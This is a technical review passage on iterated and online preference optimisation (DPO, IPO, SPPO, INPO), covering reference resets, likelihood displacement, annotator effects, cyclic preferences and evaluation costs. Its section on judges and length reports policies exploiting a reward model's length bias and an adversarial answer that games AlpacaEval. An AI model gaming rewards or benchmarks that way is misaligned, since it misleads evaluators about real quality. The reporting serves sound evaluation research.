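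On models of up to about one billion parameters, the KL divergence grew much less over several epochs than under DPO, with similar or better preference accuracy. The theory is weaker than the experiments. The KL bound assumes that the probability ratios stay within the interval for responses in the dataset, but the KL divergence also depends on responses outside the dataset. As written, the clip also does not stop a response's probability from changing, because the log-ratio it multiplies still has a gradient.

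### Keeping or resetting the reference

If DPO keeps a fixed reference while the current policy supplies the responses, the exact result of a round is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(s_t(y)/β)

where s_t holds the scores fitted in round t. If the reference resets to π_t, then π_t replaces π_ref in this formula and the changes accumulate.

Bradley-Terry preferences make the contrast plain, because s_t is then the same reward r in every round. With a fixed reference, the first exact round already reaches the KL-regularised optimum, and later rounds return the same policy. New data can still improve the estimate of r. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that exact online DPO of this sort produces the same policies as refitting a reward model on the same comparisons and solving the KL-regularised problem again, and it carries over a bound on regret.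 With a reset reference, T rounds give

π_{T+1}(y) ∝ π_1(y) exp(T r(y)/β)

which is what a single run with KL coefficient β/T would give. Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore amount to one run at 0.033.

Outside Bradley-Terry, a fixed reference brings DPO close to the anchored methods. Suppose each update uses new responses and the log-ratios against π_ref are small. The expected DPO gradient is then approximately 2β times the gradient of

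P(π ≻ π_t) − (β/4) KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with π_t held fixed. This is the self-play gradient of the regularised preference game, with a penalty weight of β/4. At β = 0.1, the weight is only 0.025, which is worth remembering when comparing DPO's β with the KL coefficient in INPO or online IPO.

### Iterated DPO when a reward exists

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, analyse iterated DPO with a reset reference under Bradley-Terry preferences. The exact update multiplies π_t(y) by exp(r(y)/β) and normalises. Averaging its logarithm over a target policy π*, and then eliminating log Z_t, gives

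KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) − (1/β) [E_{π*} r − E_{π_{t+1}} r]

If no policy has a higher mean reward than π*, the last bracket cannot be negative, so the distance to π* shrinks each round by at least KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t), the distance between successive policies.

Li and colleagues define π* as the policy proportional to exp(r). This policy does not maximise the reward, so their result fails for the target they name. The earlier Bradley-Terry example, with rewards 0, log 2 and log 4, is a counterexample. The table uses β = 1.

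| Policy | A | B | C | KL from "always C" | KL from the exp(r) policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| Round 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Round 2 | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.727 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Round 3 | 0.027 | 0.108 | 0.865 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The policy passes close to the exp(r) policy and then moves towards the single best response. The proof is sound if π* always chooses C.

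Plain mirror descent converges to the same policy as repeated exact DPO. Under Bradley-Terry, the response with the highest reward also has the highest win rate against any policy, so its probability rises in every round. Near convergence, each exact DPO round at β = 1 multiplies the odds of B against C by 0.5, and each mirror descent step with η = 4 multiplies them by 0.51.

Convergence in this sense may not be desirable, because the final policy gives one answer to each prompt and nothing penalises its distance from the original model. With a fixed reference, DPO would have stopped at the round 1 policy.

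### Iterated DPO on circular preferences

If an equilibrium gives every response positive probability, each response wins half the time against it, so DPO fits equal scores there and leaves the policy unchanged. Near this equilibrium, the scores are nearly equal, and exact DPO with a reset reference behaves like mirror descent with η = 4/β. It therefore spirals outward as the plain mirror descent update does, however large β is.

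Chen and colleagues work this out for rock, paper, scissors, where each option beats the next with probability 1/2 + a. Near the even mixture, one exact round of DPO multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by

√(α² + 16a²λ²/(3β²))

Here α is the weight on the current policy in the reference, and it ranges from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a full reset. λ is the share of responses that come from the current policy. Their β is the inverse of the one used here. The formula for IPO uses η in place of 4/β.

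With a full reset, the factor is above 1 whenever the policy generates any of the data. A fixed reference brings it below 1 only if β is large enough. For two-to-one preferences, a is 1/6 and β must exceed 0.38. At β = 0.1, the factor is 3.8, so the policy would still oscillate around the equilibrium if each round were solved exactly. Drawing half the responses from a fixed, even mixture would halve the factor to 1.9, which is still above 1. The anchored methods avoid the oscillation by moving only part of the way in each round, and DPO can do the same by stopping early.

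Chen and colleagues examined real ratings using prompts with four responses from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset. For each pair of responses, they picked a quality at random, such as correctness or verbosity, and converted the difference in human scores into a preference probability. Of 7,497 prompts, 118 gave circular preferences and 4,924 gave strongly transitive ones, in which a preference never weakens as two responses get further apart in the ranking. These counts depend on how the preferences were constructed, so they do not estimate how often people's preferences are circular.

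In simulations of exact IPO updates, run without a language model, resetting the reference or taking larger steps made the circular cases oscillate more and pushed the transitive ones towards a single response. The theorems for DPO predict the same two outcomes. Based on these counts, collapse onto one response seems to be a more common danger than oscillation.

### When the preferred response loses probability

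Wu and colleagues argue against pairwise losses, which fit only the gap between two responses. They cite theoretical and experimental work by Pal and colleagues from 2024, which they summarise as showing that DPO lowers the losing response's likelihood while barely changing the winner's. Later papers report that both likelihoods often fall. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred response becomes more likely relative to its rival but less likely in absolute terms.

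A single gradient step shows how it can happen. A small DPO step on one pair changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to

‖g(y_w)‖² − g(y_w)·g(y_l)

This is negative if the two gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is longer. The gap still widens, because its change is proportional to ‖g(y_w) − g(y_l)‖². *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a similar result for DPO and also finds that the problem arises when the two responses are similar. If each response had its own score, the winner's log-probability would change by 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), which is always positive, so a single step on a pair causes displacement only through shared parameters. The gradient of a log-probability also tends to grow as the probability falls. This may explain why, in a run from the same paper, the winner's probability rose at first and fell only after the loser's had been falling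 for some time.

Other explanations may apply. *LeanPO* (2025), which studies video models, lists limited model capacity, conflicting gradients from different examples and a poor starting point after supervised fine-tuning.

The winner's probability can fall even when the update is correct. Log-ratios average −KL(π_t ‖ π_θ) over responses sampled from π_t, so random pairs of these responses must lose log-probability on average. In the running example at η = 10, the exact mirror descent step lowers the losers' log-probability by 0.37 nats on average and the winners' by 0.13. B beats C 70% of the time, but A is common enough, and beats both often enough, that the update should lower both. The probability they lose goes to A, which training has also scored, whereas displacement does harm when the probability goes to responses that nobody has scored.

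### Remedies

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 stored pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data and measured how training shifted probability. The table gives changes in log-probability, in nats, relative to the supervised model.

| Method | Preferred minus rejected | Preferred | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
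| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

In the paper that introduces Gate-DPO, preferred responses became about 150,000 times less likely under DPO, while the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9. Gate-DPO reduces the rejected response's influence once its tokens have a low average probability. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the scores towards fixed targets, much as SPPO does.

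IPO is also a pairwise loss, yet it removes more than 90% of the fall, so most of the damage in this experiment came from a loss that never stops widening the gap. The fixed targets in Cal-DPO account for the last two nats, enough to turn a small fall into a small rise. All these figures come from one small model trained for five or six epochs on responses it did not generate, a setting where displacement is likely to be severe.

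Other remedies change the penalty or the optimiser. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other divergences chosen to stop both probabilities from going to zero. *Stable Preference Optimization* uses a bilevel method, which nests one optimisation problem inside another. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* perturbs the parameters and looks for changes that raise the winner's probability and lower the loser's, instead of following the gradient of the gap between them.

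When the labels for a winner and a loser are certain, SPPO's first update points in the same direction as DPO's, so the winner's probability can fall for the same reason, even though SPPO uses pointwise targets. The targets correct this only later, and only if the policy can reach them, so at SPPO's η of 1000 there is almost no correction.

Within a round, a pairwise loss can still lower the probability of both responses and shift it to some other response. New samples can correct this only in the next round, when the other response, if it has become common, appears among the samples and the annotator can reject it. This check works fully only if the model generates both responses in each pair. *SPACE* (2025) examines training where a human-written response always wins and the previous model's response always loses. It argues that the IPO and SimPO losses still have this weakness there because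 they fit only the gap between the two responses, and it proposes a noise-contrastive loss instead.

Experiments so far do not isolate the effect of new samples. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared offline DPO with online GRPO at several KL weights. At low weights, DPO often lost the required output format, while GRPO kept it because every malformed answer immediately received a reward of −1. But GRPO differs from DPO in its loss and reward as well as its data. A cleaner test would use the same pairwise loss and judge on stored and new responses, and track the probability of the preferred responses.

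Li and colleagues provide some evidence on pointwise targets in the human-against-model setting. Their method, SPIF, fits scores of 0.5 for the human response and −0.5 for the model's. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B reached 88.6% accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems with SPIF, compared with 87.2% with SPACE and 86.3% with SPIN, which uses the DPO loss. Mistral-7B reached 40.4% with SPIF, 39.5% with SPACE and 39.1% with SPIN. The targets may not account for all of these small gains, because SPIF also penalises changes in the scores between rounds. Accuracy also does not measure whether the human responses became more likely.

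## What produces the measured gains

A method that beats DPO in a published table usually differs from the DPO baseline in several ways. It may train on new responses instead of stored ones, use an extra model to label the responses, minimise a different loss, and get more careful tuning. A few studies change one of these at a time.

### Fresh responses with the loss held fixed

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared offline and online training with the same IPO loss, changing only the source of the responses. Offline runs used pairs from public datasets, and online runs used new pairs generated by the policy during training. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model was used in place of human raters to relabel the datasets and judge the final policies. A smaller preference model, trained on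 the same relabelled pairs, labelled the online responses, so both kinds of run started with the same information about preferences.

At equal KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally won more often than offline training on all four datasets. Its best scores were also higher. Tuning probably doesn't explain the difference, because the offline runs were swept over learning rates, penalty weights and training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting. Earlier work had, however, tuned that setting on one of the four tasks.

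They then saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. The two runs had the same coverage and labels, yet on most datasets (Chatbot Arena was the exception) the shuffled run did little better than ordinary offline training. The total loss over a set of pairs doesn't depend on their order, so order can matter only because training stops before reaching the minimum. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the responses need only be roughly up to date with the policy.

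Using higher-quality responses did not make up for the lack of responses from the model being trained. Offline training on pairs of responses from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, produced a policy only slightly better than the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how old the training responses were. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and copied its weights to the response generator every s updates. Setting s = 1 is fully online training, while the offline run used responses from the starting model throughout. Every mathematics run used the same answer-checking program as the annotator, and every chat run used the same reward model. The table gives accuracy on Math500 and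 length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | – | – | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
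| DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved just over half of the online gain on Math500, but only a quarter of it on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge. Copying the weights every 10 updates instead of every update caused little loss on most measures. Even an interval of 100 updates worked well on mathematics, but it was too unstable to use on chat. SPPO's rounds last about 310 updates, longer than any of these intervals.

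The comparison may be confounded because, in some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues reset the reference policy whenever they refreshed the generator. A smaller s therefore also let the policy move further from the original model.

### The annotator's share

The online runs in the first study had a separate preference model, which offline training lacked. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that this model explains a large part of the gap. They used the DPO loss and the same initial pairs for both offline and iterated training. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, and a larger "gold" reward model labelled the initial pairs and scored the results. Iterated DPO got its labels from a separate reward model, built from the same Pythia checkpoint and trained only on the initial pairs.

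The paper also tests iterated DPO without that reward model, using the policy's own log-ratios to label new responses. It also tests an offline method, DP3O, which mixes the reward model's probabilities into the stored labels. Each win rate below is the average of two results, one against the starting model and one against the dataset's preferred responses.

| Method | New responses | Separate reward model | Average win rate |
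|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | No | 63.3% |
| DP3O | No | Yes | 68.0% |
| Iterated DPO, labels from the policy | Yes | No | 66.8% |
| Iterated DPO | Yes | Yes | 72.7% |

New responses alone add 3.5 points, the reward model alone adds 4.7, and the two together add 9.4. These figures separate the two effects only roughly, because DP3O also uses probabilities where the other methods use a plain winner and loser, and the experiment had only 4,700 training prompts.

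A reward model may extract information from the preference pairs better than DPO does, although it cannot contain more information than the pairs it is trained on. When Zhang and colleagues assigned the training labels at random, DPO memorised them almost perfectly, while a reward model with the same backbone could not fit them. A policy used as a classifier therefore fits noise more easily than a reward model does.

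They suggest that Tang and colleagues overlooked the annotator's quality. But a preference model had already labelled the shuffled pairs in that earlier study, and the policy trained on them still fell short. A good annotator and responses from the current policy both seem to matter.

Training in rounds can also amplify a bad annotator's mistakes. With 30% of the initial labels flipped, iterated DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, iterated DPO fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO scored 37.6%. At that noise level, the iterated policy won 17% of comparisons with its starting model.

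### What is left for the loss

GRPO and online DPO have very different losses, but they scored within a point of each other on Math500 when trained on equally fresh responses. On Arena-Hard, DPO led by 5 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and GRPO led by 4 points with GPT-4o. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried a DPO loss averaged over every correct–incorrect pair in a group of responses, and a mixture of that loss with GRPO's. Neither made a substantial difference on mathematics.

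They also tested adding a term to DPO that directly raises the winner's log-probability. The test is relevant to pointwise losses such as SPPO's, whose supporters argue that pairwise training can lower the winner's probability. The added term gave no benefit, because the winner's log-probability did not fall much in their online and semi-online runs. In Tang and colleagues' study, by contrast, the winners in the stored dataset became less likely in every run, and the fall was steepest offline.

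The loss can change how much fresh data matters, though. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the preferred response in each pair, the policy trained on shuffled online data performed about as well as the online one, so the order of the data mattered much less than it did with IPO.

Unlike these tests, the experiments on MNPO, the method with several opponents, include a loss derived from mirror descent with win rates. Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with four earlier methods and their own, and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. On AlpacaEval, INPO scored 56.1%, SPPO 56.0% and DPO 54.4%. On Arena-Hard, INPO scored 48.0%, DPO 45.6% and SPPO 43.9%. INPO's leads over DPO here are much smaller than the 14 points by which it beat iterated DPO in its own paper.

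The DPO baseline is described only as a run of Hugging Face's standard trainer, so it may not have had new responses in each round. If it didn't, fresh data explains part of this already small gap. In the SPPO paper's experiments, DPO, IPO and SPPO were within about a point of each other after one round, when all three had trained on responses from the same model.

### How often preferences run in a circle

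The equilibrium methods have a theoretical advantage when no reward can represent the preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward can reproduce the majority's choices if and only if those choices contain no cycle. They then assume that at least three labellers each draw a ranking of n responses at random from a family of distributions called the Luce model, and show that the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows.

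This is a theorem about an assumed population, not a measurement. In its simplest case, every ranking is equally likely. A very large population would then split evenly on every pair, which Bradley-Terry can represent with equal rewards, so the cycles come from polling only a few people. Cycles are also uncommon when there are few responses. With three labellers and three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (one in 18) produce a cycle.

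A cycle affects the unpenalised equilibrium only when no response beats all the others in a majority vote. Liu and colleagues show that such a winner also becomes rare, with a probability that falls roughly as 1/√n for three labellers. But this result assumes bounded weights in the Luce model, so every labeller must have some minimum chance of preferring any response, however bad, to any other. That assumption fails when labellers agree that a correct answer beats gibberish.

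Cycles do occur in language models' judgements. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared the outputs of three models at a time and found non-transitive preferences in all four scenarios with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. These preferences generally became more common as the compared models got closer in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less consistent than GPT-4 Turbo in every scenario, perhaps because it could not tell the answers apart and relied on biases such as favouring one position. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier work tried six prompt templates for the judge, with limited success.

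Chen and colleagues analysed HelpSteer's human ratings and found cycles in 1.6% of prompts under one method of turning ratings into preferences.

If cycles occur mostly between answers of similar quality, ignoring them may do little harm. If three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 52% of the time, a policy that always gives the same one loses at most 52% of comparisons, while the equilibrium policy loses at most 50%. The loss is larger when a judge assigns extreme probabilities to near-identical answers, as PairRM often did. But those preferences are probably errors, and an equilibrium policy would reproduce them.

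Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a scalar reward can be adequate. They used a language model as a judge to define the true preferences, which therefore did not have to follow the Bradley-Terry model. A Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 82.4% of the judge's choices, while a second language model, trained to compare pairs directly, predicted 68.3%. However, the two predictors had different base models, and the test does not distinguish cyclic preferences from ordinary noise in the remaining errors.

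Tests on preferences with known cycles mostly involve small games and simulations, such as SPO's three populations. The language model benchmarks are a poor test of how well a method handles cycles. Tsai and colleagues note that their DNO experiments did not test intransitive preferences. The MNPO experiments took their main training labels from ArmoRM, which gives each response a single score, so those labels could not contain cycles. INPO gained 5 points on AlpacaEval when a pairwise preference model replaced a reward model, but that may be because the pairwise model was more accurate.

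### Judges, length and tuning

The same model is often used both to help train a policy and to grade it. GPT-4o had both roles in Tsai and colleagues' main runs, and its answers were the preferred ones in 23% to 67% of the training pairs, depending on the round. Tsai and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues on "preference leakage", a judge's bias towards models trained on data from a related model. In that work, the average leakage score was about 24% when the same model generated the training data and judged the results, and 3% to 9% when the generator and judge were different models from the same family.

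AlpacaEval is easy to exploit. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Zheng and colleagues, who gave the same adversarial answer to every prompt. That answer had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, higher than any model in the table of online and offline DPO. Ordinary training may never produce such a trick, but we can't rule it out from a high score.

Models that improve on chat benchmarks can also get worse at other tasks. Online DPO on chat prompts nearly doubled Llama's AlpacaEval score, as judged by GPT-4o, but lowered the model's Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together avoided this loss.

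Response length complicates the comparison further. Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers grow longer in their online chat runs as the policy exploited the reward model's bias towards length, so they chose checkpoints by a length-normalised reward. After the DNO run on Llama, the median answer was about 1,000 characters shorter than the mean, and about 5% of answers reached or nearly reached the generation limit. A few very long outputs therefore account for much of the increase in the mean.

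Unequal tuning can produce a lead as large as most of the disputed ones. Tsai and colleagues tried only two learning rates, and switching between them changed win rates by 5 to 10 points. Their SPPO and online DPO runs finished below the untrained model, so they drew no conclusions about either method. For MNPO, Wu and colleagues tried six values for the weights on past policies and five for the step size. They ran the baselines with official code or published settings, which other teams had chosen for other models.

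Most papers report one training run per method, so their standard errors reflect only the variation from the choice of test prompts. Wu and colleagues repeated their main AlpacaEval comparison three times with each of three judges.

| Judge | DPO | INPO | INPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3 ± 1.3 | 49.3 ± 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.9 ± 0.5 | 47.8 ± 0.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0 ± 0.3 | 56.2 ± 0.1 | 2.2 |

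INPO leads under every judge, but its lead varies almost fourfold between judges. The standard deviations with the newer judges are so small that they probably come from repeated evaluations of the same trained models. If so, they do not measure how much the result would change with a new training run.

### What the methods cost

Estimating a win rate takes more comparisons than getting a single label. The table counts the comparisons under the settings used in the main experiments. Its last column lists the policies whose log-probabilities appear in the loss, where π_θ is the model being trained.

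| Method | New responses per prompt | Annotation per prompt | Policies in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0 | Stored label | π_θ, π_ref |
| Online DPO or IPO | 2 | 1 comparison | π_θ, π_ref |
| SPPO | 5 | 10 comparisons | π_θ, π_t |
| INPO | 8 | 11 comparisons | π_θ, π_t, π_ref |
| DNO, practical version | 5, plus the teacher's | 1 query that scores all six | π_θ, π_t |

Ten comparisons per prompt take little compute with a judge as small as PairRM, but with a commercial model they would account for most of the cost. Comparing all pairs of five responses for UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts would take about 640,000 calls, or twice that if the judge saw each pair in both orders. Tsai and colleagues needed only about 128,000 calls, half of them to write the teacher's answers, because each rating query covered all six responses. However, GPT-4o sometimes returned too few scores, and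 its own answer was always listed last, so any position bias affected the same candidate every time.

Generation and training usually take longer than annotation. Each DNO round took three to four hours to generate responses on four A100 GPUs, about two hours to rate them and six to eight hours to train. For the smaller Pythia model, Zhang and colleagues report 0.92 hours for offline DPO, 1.55 for DP3O and 2.67 for iterated DPO. Iterated DPO requires most of the same generation as SPPO or INPO, so generation time is a reason to prefer offline training but not to prefer one loss to another.

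Memory use depends on the implementation. Frozen policies such as π_t and π_ref need not stay in memory during a round if the trainer computes their log-probabilities beforehand. Tsai and colleagues avoided storing a second copy of the model by training small adapter matrices and switching them off to recover π_t. It is harder to save memory with fully online methods, because the generator and the annotator must stay available throughout training. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 more for generation and scoring. Copying weights to the generator less often lets it run in parallel with training.

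### A comparison that would isolate the loss

A comparison that measures what the loss contributes should start every method from the same checkpoint and train it on the same responses, with the same annotator and the same rule for choosing pairs. This is straightforward in the first round, but from the second round on, the models differ and so do their responses. One set of runs could have each model generate its own data, and another could train all the models on the same responses. Comparing the two sets of runs would separate the loss's direct effect from its effect on later data.

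Each loss also needs the same number of trials to tune its learning rate and coefficients, and these settings should be chosen on separate prompts. Using equal settings would not be fair, because β = 0.1 in DPO and η = 1000 in SPPO are not on a common scale. Reporting scores at equal KL divergence from the starting model would show whether one loss is better or has only moved the policy further. SPPO's comparison with DPO came close to this design by changing only the loss within one pipeline, but its lead was two thirds smaller against Snorkel's separately tuned DPO model.

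The final judge should come from a different model family than the annotator, and each method should be trained several times. The test set must also be larger than AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts. When two models have win rates near 50%, it can take up to 5,000 prompts per model for a 2-point difference to equal two standard errors, although comparing them on the same prompts can reduce that number.

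Testing whether a method gets closer to an equilibrium requires a separate experiment, with an annotator that has known preference cycles among good responses and a measure of how easily an opponent can exploit the final policy. Researchers could measure this exploitability by training new opponents against each finished model and recording how often the strongest one wins according to the training annotator.
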